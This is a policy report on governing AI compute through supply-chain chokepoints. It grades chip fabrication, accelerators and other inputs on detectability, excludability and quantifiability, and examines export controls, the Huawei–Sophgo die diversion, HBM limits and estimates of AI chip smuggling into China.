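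Farrell and Newman illustrate these conditions with two networks. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send payment instructions, served about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its headquarters are near Brussels, so the United States needs European cooperation to exploit it fully. When the two sides agree, they can monitor payments and also cut countries off from the network. The internet has hubs too. Without its allies' help, the United States can make the companies that run them hand over information, but it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand that those companies cut off another country.

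The US government's legal position on AI chips has been roughly the reverse of its position on the internet. It had an established export-control office that could block sales, but its requirement that owners report large clusters rested on an executive order, which the next administration revoked. An authority can therefore have strong legal power for one criterion and weak power for another at the same link in the supply chain. For chips, that power also depends on allies, since the leading makers of lithography machines and processors are in the Netherlands and Taiwan, respectively.

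Scholars disagree about how long such power lasts. Farrell and Newman say that hubs reinforce themselves and resist change in the short to medium term, while Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected these imbalances to shrink as others filled the gaps. Some of Farrell and Newman's reasons also apply to chips, especially economies of scale and learning from experience. Others apply less well. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, but a chip buyer gains much less from other people's purchases (shared software is a partial exception). One of Farrell and Newman's own examples also suggests that a chokepoint can push adversaries to seek alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain nearly monopolized the communications that international trade relied on and planned to use this against its adversaries' economies, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

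That response suggests that threatening to cut someone off may be more useful than doing it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the concept as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A ban reduces that advantage because it gives the other side a strong reason to build an alternative. A threat also gives them a reason, but a weaker one while supplies continue.

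### Making companies enforce the rules

States usually rely on companies to operate chokepoints, for example by refusing a sale or closing an account. Legal scholars have long studied when this is a good idea. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should punish people who could have prevented misconduct but neither committed it nor profited most from it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. He defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation.

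His definition closely matches excludability. It also implies necessity, because a refusal disrupts nothing if the wrongdoer can manage without the gatekeeper or find another. It doesn't require the gatekeepers to be few or their services to be measurable. A town's lawyers can be gatekeepers even if there are hundreds of them, as long as they all face the same penalty for helping a wrongdoer. Uniform penalties are therefore an alternative to concentration, but they require a legal system that reaches every gatekeeper, which is hard to arrange for companies in many countries.

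Kraakman also considers the gatekeeper's motives. The compute criteria cover whether someone can deny access, while he asks how the law can induce that person to do it and what drawbacks that has. Liability can outweigh a cloud provider's profit from a suspicious customer, but it also makes cautious companies turn away innocent customers.

Others doubt that gatekeeper liability is worth imposing. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls it difficult if not impossible to justify to policymakers who are wary of imposing more of it. Such liability has to deter wrongdoing more cheaply than punishing only the people and companies directly responsible. This objection is strong for ordinary corporate misconduct but weaker for the catastrophes that most concern researchers who study compute.

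### Delay, lawful users and distance from the harm

A control may satisfy every criterion and still arrive too late. Limits or meters built into chips are an example. They are the mechanisms a treaty would most need, and also the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If the companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, widespread use would come between October 2031 and April 2034. He thinks chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough to impose the mechanisms for about the same length of time.

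*Illustration 9.* Suppose, as in Illustration 5, that the excluded country needs eight years to make its own equivalent chips. A mechanism that takes five and a half years to become widespread will be useful for about two and a half years before the country no longer needs the controlled chips, and one that takes eight years will never be useful. A cloud provider can close an account the same day, so this calculation favors controls on rented computing if the customer can't go elsewhere.

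A chokepoint should also do little harm to lawful users. Export controls work at the level of countries and organizations because a government can't reliably see what buyers do with the chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that the controls therefore also block harmless scientific work, including work that might have benefited the country imposing them. The controls reduce the revenue of chip companies in democracies and increase international tension. They can also make researchers feel they are under suspicion because of their background. Backup generators would do badly on this test too, because hospitals need them. AI accelerators do much better, since a rule limited to them leaves nearly all other computing unaffected.

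Finally, a control can be too far from the conduct that causes harm. The maker of a lithography machine can't know what models developers will train years later on chips made with it. A cloud provider knows who is renting its chips, and a developer can test what its model does. An authority acting as early in the supply chain as the machine maker has to guess who will misuse the technology, which is why Sastry and colleagues call the allocation of compute a blunt tool. They defend acting early by comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates some ingredients of chemical weapons because the consequences of misuse are so severe.

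The most concentrated steps in the AI supply chain, lithography and advanced fabrication, are among the farthest from any harm. An authority that regulates steps closer to the harm learns more about what people are doing, but it usually has to deal with more firms.

### Abuse of power, and compute as a blunt proxy

A chokepoint is as useful to a bad government as to a good one. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors, and that a database of everyone's computing would attract spies. They also note that centralized power has a history of entrenching inequality, suppressing dissent and producing poor economic decisions. Their reassurance that control over computation is "fairly widely distributed" is only partly convincing, because they also describe the supply chain for AI chips as extremely concentrated. They observe that the companies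 in that supply chain don't seem to use their position for political ends but might in the future.

Delegating the work to companies doesn't remove the problem. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of firms that regulators require to police other firms, finds the approach promising for agencies with few resources but warns that bad design creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". A customer can normally challenge a government agency's refusal in court, but may have much less recourse against a cloud provider that closes its account on a regulator's informal advice.

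Another option is to divide the power. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would start a very large training run only if several parties had digitally signed an approval, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This would stop any party from acting alone, but it would give every signatory a veto over the technology. They present the idea as speculative.

The opposite complaint is that compute is a blunt proxy, so controls on it will miss some of the danger. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. A harmful model of similar size would fall below most thresholds. Compute controls also can't reach someone running a small model on a phone. Sastry and colleagues accept both points and say that such models need other kinds of regulation.

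They propose five guardrails:

- Leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing out of the controls.
- Use methods that protect privacy, such as asking cloud providers only for chip types and hours.
- Restrict compute only for risks that justify prevention.
- Review the list of controlled technologies and the thresholds at least once a year.
- Write limits and procedures into law, including judicial review, public comment, protection for whistleblowers and an internal inspector.

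The guardrail on small-scale computing does a lot to protect ordinary users. Sastry and colleagues say that renting enough computing for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. Their inputs produce that figure for a run the size of GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 operations. For 10^26, the same inputs give about $520 million, even further beyond what a university could pay. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and at the usual rate the same run would cost $16 million to $33 million after a decade. Without regular reviews, the threshold would gradually extend to much smaller organizations.

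Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite problem. If governments follow their advice, people will increasingly be able to reach risky capabilities on hardware that nobody governs. They propose using the period of control to build defenses with the most powerful, governable computers. That will be enough only if defenses can keep up, which the criteria can't settle. The legal safeguards are also limited, because they can restrain a government that obeys its courts but offer little protection against one that ignores them, which would still control the chokepoint.

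### Combining the grades

Sastry and colleagues do not add up their grades. The totals below count low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

| Input or output | Average of the three criteria | Average including concentration | Weakest of the three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.00 | 3.00 | High |
| Data | 1.67 | 1.50 | Low |
| Algorithms | 1.33 | 1.50 | Low |
| Talent | 1.67 | 1.75 | Low |
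| Trained model | 1.33 | 1.75 | Low |

Compute ranks first however the grades are combined, so the 2024 paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on the method. The order of the others changes with the method. For example, trained models move from joint last to joint second when concentration is included. Concentration already contributes to some of the other grades, so an average that includes it counts it twice.

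The choice of rule matters more when a link has mixed grades. Suppose one link is high on detectability and quantifiability but low on excludability, and another is medium on all three. If high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, the first link has the higher average, 2.33 to 2. The second link ranks higher if links are compared by their weakest grade. It is also the only one that qualifies if the rule requires at least medium on all three criteria. Neither qualifies if the rule requires high on all three.

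There is a good argument for rating a link by its weakest grade. If a control works only when the authority manages to detect, measure and deny, its chance of working can't exceed its chance at the hardest of the three. *Illustration 10.* If high means a 90 percent chance of success, medium 50 and low 10, and the three chances are independent, the first link works about 8 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and the second 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if low means 20 percent, the first link works about 16 percent of the time and is the better choice. Three labels are therefore too coarse to rank two such links with confidence.

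Averaging the grades makes sense when strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another. If a foundry refuses every order without a license, the government has less need to look for secret buyers. Many measures don't need all three criteria. A register of chips requires detection and measurement but not the power to confiscate chips. A ban on selling AI chips to a country depends mostly on the ability to deny access. A limit on the size of training runs needs all three. A sensible rule is therefore to decide what a measure is for, and then look at the weakest grade among the criteria it needs.

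### The scale

There appears to be no published scale for grading the separate links of the supply chain. The high, medium and low grades used throughout follow a working scale devised for this comparison, and a different scale could produce different grades. The table gives an example of each grade.

| Grade | Detectability and quantifiability | Excludability |
|---|---|---|
| High | No help from the governed party: the location of a very large data center | Denial holds: a cloud provider closing one customer's account |
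| Medium | Help from a third party: a site's owner, named in permits | Denial leaks or has partial substitutes: export controls on new chips |
| Low | Only the governed party's own account: the amount of text used in a training run | No way to take access back: published model weights |

This report doesn't grade necessity, concentration, delay, harm to lawful users, legal reach or distance from the harm, because a figure such as the number of firms or years is more informative than the word "medium".

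The grades also depend on whom a rule governs. A rule on training runs governs the developer, so the cloud provider is a third party, and its billing records can raise quantifiability from low to medium. If the provider and the developer belong to the same company, as Google's cloud business and Google DeepMind do, there is no third party, and quantifiability stays low.

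## Chip fabrication against the criteria

Making an AI accelerator involves four steps that very few firms can perform: building the lithography machines, printing the processor, making the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging the processor and memory together. Concentration is strongest at this layer, so if it helps with the other criteria, we should see the effect here.

| Step | Suppliers | Their position | Share of 2025 output bought by the four largest AI chip designers |
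|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole maker | Does not apply |
| Leading-edge processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 percent of output | About 12 percent |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | No rival at similar scale or yield | Over 90 percent |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all output | Over 90 percent |

The purchase shares are Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. These shares matter for monitoring AI chips in particular. Most advanced processors go into phones, computers and other products, so an inspector at a TSMC fab would see mainly those, while one on the packaging line would see almost only AI accelerators.

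TSMC's packaging process, called CoWoS, places the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. According to Epoch AI, it was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. But TSMC expanded capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. *Masters of the Supply Chain*, a report by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, puts TSMC's target for the end of 2026 at 140,000. One firm can therefore still dominate a step after the shortage there ends. A packaging shortage limits everyone's output for a year or two, but governments can make use of TSMC's position for longer.

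Memory has become the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for 63 percent of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, and the processor for only 13 to 14 percent.

### Hiding a fab and hiding a customer

A leading-edge fab costs more than $10 billion, takes years to build, and needs machines from a few suppliers who know where they delivered each one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can make frontier AI chips in a covert fab today, and they expect this to hold for some years. They would be less confident if dangerous models came to need less computing power, because an older and simpler fab could then supply enough chips.

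*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes three ways to make chips in secret and how to detect each. Inspectors can look for undeclared fabs by using satellites and tracking equipment makers' sales. They can look for undeclared machines inside a declared fab by comparing the building with its plans and searching for secret rooms. If a fab under-reports its output, its purchases of materials may reveal the discrepancy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspection of fabs, using human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, as highly feasible with less than a year of preparation.

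Verifying that a chip contains only what its design specifies is harder. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey from April 2026, finds that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering between design and production. This matters a lot for a treaty that relies on meters or limits built into the chips, because inspectors would have to trust that the fab had built these features correctly. It matters little for a ban on production.

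A visible fab can also make chips for a hidden customer. The best-documented case involves Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend accelerators. US rules bar it from ordering advanced chips from TSMC. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer). Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, citing Reuters, reports that the die matched chips TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC notified the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

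The discovery came too late to stop the supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. A later CSIS publication, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, says "more than 2 million chips" instead of dies. The difference matters because Huawei's next model, the 910C, joins two dies in one chip.

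*Illustration 11.* Sophgo's payments give a rough check on the officials' figure. Epoch AI estimates that Sophgo bought about $500 million of wafers and that each die measures about 665 square millimeters, so about 80 fit on a standard wafer. Assuming a price of $10,000 per wafer, TSMC sold 50,000 wafers with room for 4 million dies. If half of the dies worked, Huawei got 2 million, and if 70 percent worked, it got 2.8 million. The payments are consistent with the officials' figure, but also with a considerably higher one.

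Two million dies make a million 910Cs, or about 800,000 if a fifth fail in packaging. At about 0.8 H100-equivalents each, those 800,000 chips provide some 630,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three quarters of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in 910C samples a year after the shipments stopped, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

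TSMC knew the die size, the process, the number of wafers and the buyer's name, but it did not know whose servers the dies would go into and could not have learned that from the design. The evidence came from a firm outside the supply chain that bought the finished product and cut it open. That method works only after delivery, and only on products that someone can buy.

### Why EUV machines are the easiest thing to deny

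EUV machines are more excludable than anything else in the supply chain. ASML is the only seller, and it needs a Dutch export license. A machine weighs about 180 metric tons and travels in dozens of containers, so nobody can smuggle one the way people smuggle accelerators. Unlike a chip, it also depends on its supplier's engineers and spare parts, so ASML keeps some control over it after the sale. China has no stock of them because the Netherlands has never let ASML ship one there.

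Controls on other chipmaking equipment have a more mixed record. In September 2020, BIS told the American toolmaker Applied Materials that it needed a license for certain exports to SMIC, China's leading foundry, and that December it added SMIC to its list of restricted companies. The United States extended equipment controls to advanced chipmaking across China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own rules in 2023. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* describes how Applied Materials shipped partly built machines to South Korea, finished them there, and sent them on to SMIC. The company argued that the work in Korea made them non-American products, but BIS rejected this. The company shipped about $126 million of equipment between November 2020 and July 2022, and was penalized $252.5 million in February 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes another route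 around the controls, a state-backed network of fabs tied to Huawei.

Without EUV, a chipmaker can still print fine circuits with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the same layer several times, shifted slightly each time. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. SMIC uses this method to make what it counts as 7-nanometer chips. According to Epoch AI, its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to reach at most the equivalent of 5 nanometers before 2030, because it doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after that. China is therefore still excluded from EUV, which keeps it from making the best chips but not from making less advanced ones.

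Packaging is much harder to deny to China. Chinese firms have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Epoch AI finds that many of the tools for bonding one die on top of another are not subject to US controls. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits to make up for SMIC's coarser process, but its first accelerator built this way is not due until 2030.

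### Memory as the limit on Chinese accelerators

SMIC can print far more processors than Huawei can use, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2025 SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted only about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025.

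The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Anticipating the rule, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the months before it took effect, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI models Huawei as using up its share of that stockpile in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 1.5 million Ascend units, up from 800,000 in 2025, with memory from several sources.

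| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or 2025 smuggling |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The total comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6 percent. By the table's figures, chips with foreign HBM supply about 43 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026. So the HBM control has let a good deal through, mostly in purchases that were legal when firms made them. The weakest figure is the estimate of smuggled HBM, which Epoch AI infers from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls highly speculative.

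Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from China, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11 percent. Memory would no longer be the main problem by then. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from about 3-fold to 9-fold.

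These percentages are a good measure of whether China can match the United States, but a poor one of whether it can train a particular model. At 35 percent utilization, about 184,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days. Huawei's 2026 output is nominally equivalent to nearly five times as many, but three quarters of a million of those units have slow memory, and Huawei's software is immature. When DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers could not get a run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. No single site has received many of the chips either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

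The absolute numbers also grow quickly. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it would equal most of the 20 million that existed worldwide at the end of 2025.

### Counting wafers, dies and memory

Fabs measure their activity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. Getting from there to accelerators takes several steps:

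accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per accelerator × packaging yield

Yield is the share of chips that work. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, the yield would be 12 percent for an 800-square-millimeter die and about 35 percent for a 400-square-millimeter die.

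*Illustration 12.* A fab starts 10,000 wafers a month for an accelerator with two dies of 400 square millimeters, about the size in the Ascend 950. Each wafer has room for about 143 dies, of which 50 work. Those make 25 pairs, and if a fifth fail in packaging, the wafer yields 20 accelerators. The fab can make enough processors for 200,000 accelerators a month, or 2.4 million a year, with a sixth of SMIC's expected 2026 capacity. But each accelerator needs four stacks of HBM, or 9.6 million stacks a year in total. If the country's memory makers can supply only 960,000 stacks, about what 240,000 Ascend 950DTs need, the country can finish only a tenth of the accelerators. An inspector who counted only processor wafers would overestimate output tenfold.

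Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably moved to smaller dies when it came to rely on SMIC because they give more working silicon per wafer. With the 910C's larger dies and the same defects, a wafer would give about 14 working dies, or 7 pairs. Each pair would have two thirds more silicon, but the wafer would give less than half as much working silicon.

Yield is also the figure a dishonest fab would falsify. In the illustration, the fab prints about 17 million dies a year. If it reported a yield one percentage point too low and kept the difference, it would have about 170,000 unrecorded dies, enough for nearly 70,000 accelerators. At half an H100 each, those accelerators would equal 34,000 H100s, more than three times the size below which satellites begin to miss data centers. Outsiders could not tell the false yield from a real drop in yield. Inspectors could ask to see the scrapped dies and compare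 the fab's figures with the memory makers' records, since the hidden dies would need hidden HBM.

Counting individual dies would remove the need to estimate yield for those that leave the fab. Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC very probably has the data already. Under a common industry standard, fabs burn a permanent number into each die during testing, typically encoding its production lot, wafer and position on the wafer. Anyone with access to the circuit board's test pins can read the number without opening the chip. Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list, which would make later deletions detectable while keeping the list private. He infers the list's existence from the standard and from how fabs work, and TSMC has not confirmed it. He also acknowledges that the list would show which chips exist but not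 where they went.

### The US foundry rule

The Sophgo case led BIS to issue the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025, which requires chip manufacturers to scrutinize orders from possible front companies. A foundry must presume that any processor made at about 16 nanometers or finer is a restricted AI chip. It can drop the presumption if the US government has approved the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging firm confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises in later years for packages without HBM.

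A transistor count suits the purpose because a foundry can estimate it from the die's area and the density of its own process, without relying on the customer's word. A 665-square-millimeter die at about 90 million transistors per square millimeter, typical of TSMC's 7-nanometer process, has about 60 billion, twice the limit, so the Sophgo order would have needed an approved designer. Counting transistors across the finished package and controlling who does the packaging stop a buyer from ordering small dies and joining them later. But density keeps rising, so a fixed limit would gradually catch products that have nothing to do with AI. On TSMC's process for Rubin, a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at 134 square millimeters, about the size of a phone processor.

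It is unclear whether BIS still enforces the rule in full. The rule refers to another Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said it would not enforce. The journalist Alexandra Alper reported in August 2026 that this announcement left manufacturers uncertain about the foundry rule too. In July the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter from its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, who said that the resulting loophole "remains open today". Warren wanted BIS to confirm that it was enforcing a worldwide licensing requirement meant to stop diversion through third countries. According to the letter, BIS issued guidance on May 31 and June 17 that did not mention the foundry problem.

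The complaint is bipartisan. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS for a briefing by August 31 on its plans to clarify the rule, and asked whether it had found any chips diverted because foundries had not followed the rule. Neither letter establishes that there has been another case like Sophgo's. But the Sophgo case came to light only after Huawei had the dies, so the absence of another known case is weak evidence that the rule is working.

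### Grades and delay

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Medium | Satellites can find the fab, but learning who a chip is for takes the foundry's records or a teardown |
| Excludability | High | Nobody has replaced EUV machines, although foundry orders and HBM rate only medium |
| Quantifiability | Medium | Foundries and memory makers can count dies and stacks, but an authority must get the counts from them |

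The high grade applies to the ability to make leading-edge chips. A rule meant to keep finished dies from a particular company should use the medium grade, as the Huawei case shows. If a treaty governed the foundry itself, the foundry's records would be self-reported, and quantifiability would fall to low wherever inspectors had neither access nor other firms' records to check them against.

A control on fabrication takes a long time to affect models. Epoch AI estimates that a processor wafer enters production about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging begins about 8 weeks before shipment.

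*Illustration 13.* Suppose every foundry stopped starting wafers for AI processors on January 1. The last accelerators would ship in late April. If installing them took three months, they would start work in late July, and a 90-day training run on them would end in late October. After a few more months of training and testing, the developer would release the model early the next year. Developers could train every model they had planned until then, and could keep using their existing chips afterward.

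Controls on inputs to the fab take longer to work. Chinese firms stockpiled enough HBM that the December 2024 rule won't fully limit Huawei's production until the stockpile runs out, about two years after the rule. Refusing to sell lithography machines has no effect until the buyer would have installed them and brought a production line up to volume, so it probably takes at least two to three years to affect an AI model. Lithography controls also have the longest-lasting effect. If Epoch AI is right about SMIC, the refusal to let ASML sell EUV machines to China will still be holding back Chinese chips in 2030.

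## AI accelerators against the criteria

The company that orders an accelerator knows where it is when it leaves the packaging plant, but becomes less certain of its location as the chip changes hands. US export controls work only if each chip stays with an approved owner, so smuggling into China is the best available test of how well an authority can govern accelerators after sale.

### From designer to user

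Some customers buy accelerators directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers from builders such as Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Accelerators are also sold through distributors, which normally sell to resellers rather than end customers. Three distributors are especially large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), but the resellers are many small firms around the world. Within two or three sales, accelerators move from one of the world's most concentrated markets to a very scattered one.

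Little of this trade passes through the United States. TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, and a server can go from there to Southeast Asia without reaching US customs. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher interviewed in Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says this makes it much harder for US law enforcement to notice diversion. Every sale along the way also gives smugglers another opportunity to divert chips.

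US law applies to a foreign reseller that sends controlled chips to a forbidden buyer. BIS can fine the reseller on its own authority, but a criminal case needs an arrest and usually an extradition. Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for a reseller's conduct only if they knew about it. They must ask questions when an order shows warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. These rules give sellers a reason to investigate a suspicious order, but not to follow the chips from an ordinary one. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing every chip through every sale would be infeasible.

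Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same point in the company's defense at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026. According to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026), he conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the chips came "from our customers' customers' customer" and that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any.

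Enforcement then depends on the countries where resellers operate. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Singapore does not enforce unilateral US controls, although its police have charged people with lying to server suppliers about the end users. Malaysia goes further and has required permits since 2025 to export or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million that the shipper had declared as electric components (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026).

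Chips can also go missing after they reach a data center company. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia cataloged the company's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. A nuclear inspector would calculate the same kind of gap, but the missing 50,000 doesn't show where the chips went. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. In November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List of restricted companies.

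### How many chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the first widely used estimate in Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. The paper cites six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Grunewald and Fist multiplied the estimated number of vendors in China's gray market by the estimated number of chips each one sold, repeatedly drawing both numbers from wide ranges. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

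Epoch AI made a similar estimate in April 2026 and added a second method. The table takes the 90 percent ranges for all the estimates from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Estimate | Period | Low | Median | High | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 20,000 | 140,000 | 800,000 | Chips |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 66,000 | 169,000 | 440,000 | Chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1.3 million | H100-equivalents |
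| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million | H100-equivalents |

The medians are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took much of its gray market model from CNAS.

Epoch AI's other method starts outside China, with indictments and news reports about chips leaving legitimate channels. These allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 percent, and both are disputed. Prosecutors accuse a Supermicro cofounder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China. Fortune (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that the case does not name the company. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

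After discounting the allegations, Epoch AI divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators have discovered. Its median estimate for that share is about 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The lower limit is 10 percent, and the upper limit is 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a footnote.

Epoch AI's medians imply that roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If investigators discovered 10 percent of all smuggling, the total was 1.3 million. At 25 percent it was 520,000, and at 80 percent it was about 160,000. The same evidence therefore gives totals that differ eightfold, depending on the assumed discovery rate.

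This method gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The gray-market method gives a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from each, which produces a narrower range than either method alone. The narrower range is justified if the two methods' errors are independent, but both use some of the same cases, so the true range is probably wider than published.

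Customs records provide a partial check that doesn't rely on journalists or prosecutors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling. An exporter without a permit has a reason to misdeclare the cargo, but the importer has less to hide because selling these chips inside China is legal. At the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 of them, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

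Trade statistics can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think goods are going, so a Malaysian server that reached China through Hong Kong could be counted as trade between Malaysia and China in only one country's statistics. The gap is good evidence that the smuggling was large, but a poor measure of its exact size.

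Public records of individual transactions capture far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement notices and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together these come to about half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, which seems right because it counted only chips named in the documents. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the rules tightened.

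A single investigation can still change estimates of how many chips are smuggled. In November 2026 The Information alleged that one network had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this. If the allegation is true, that network alone moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 for all smuggling over two years.

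### What the ranges imply

The estimates count against accelerators most clearly on detectability. US authorities have found large smuggling schemes, but often after most of the chips had gone, and they can't say whether the schemes they know about make up most of the trade or a tenth of it. Because authorities can't reliably see where chips are, the detection rate used in the estimates is borrowed from research on tax fraud.

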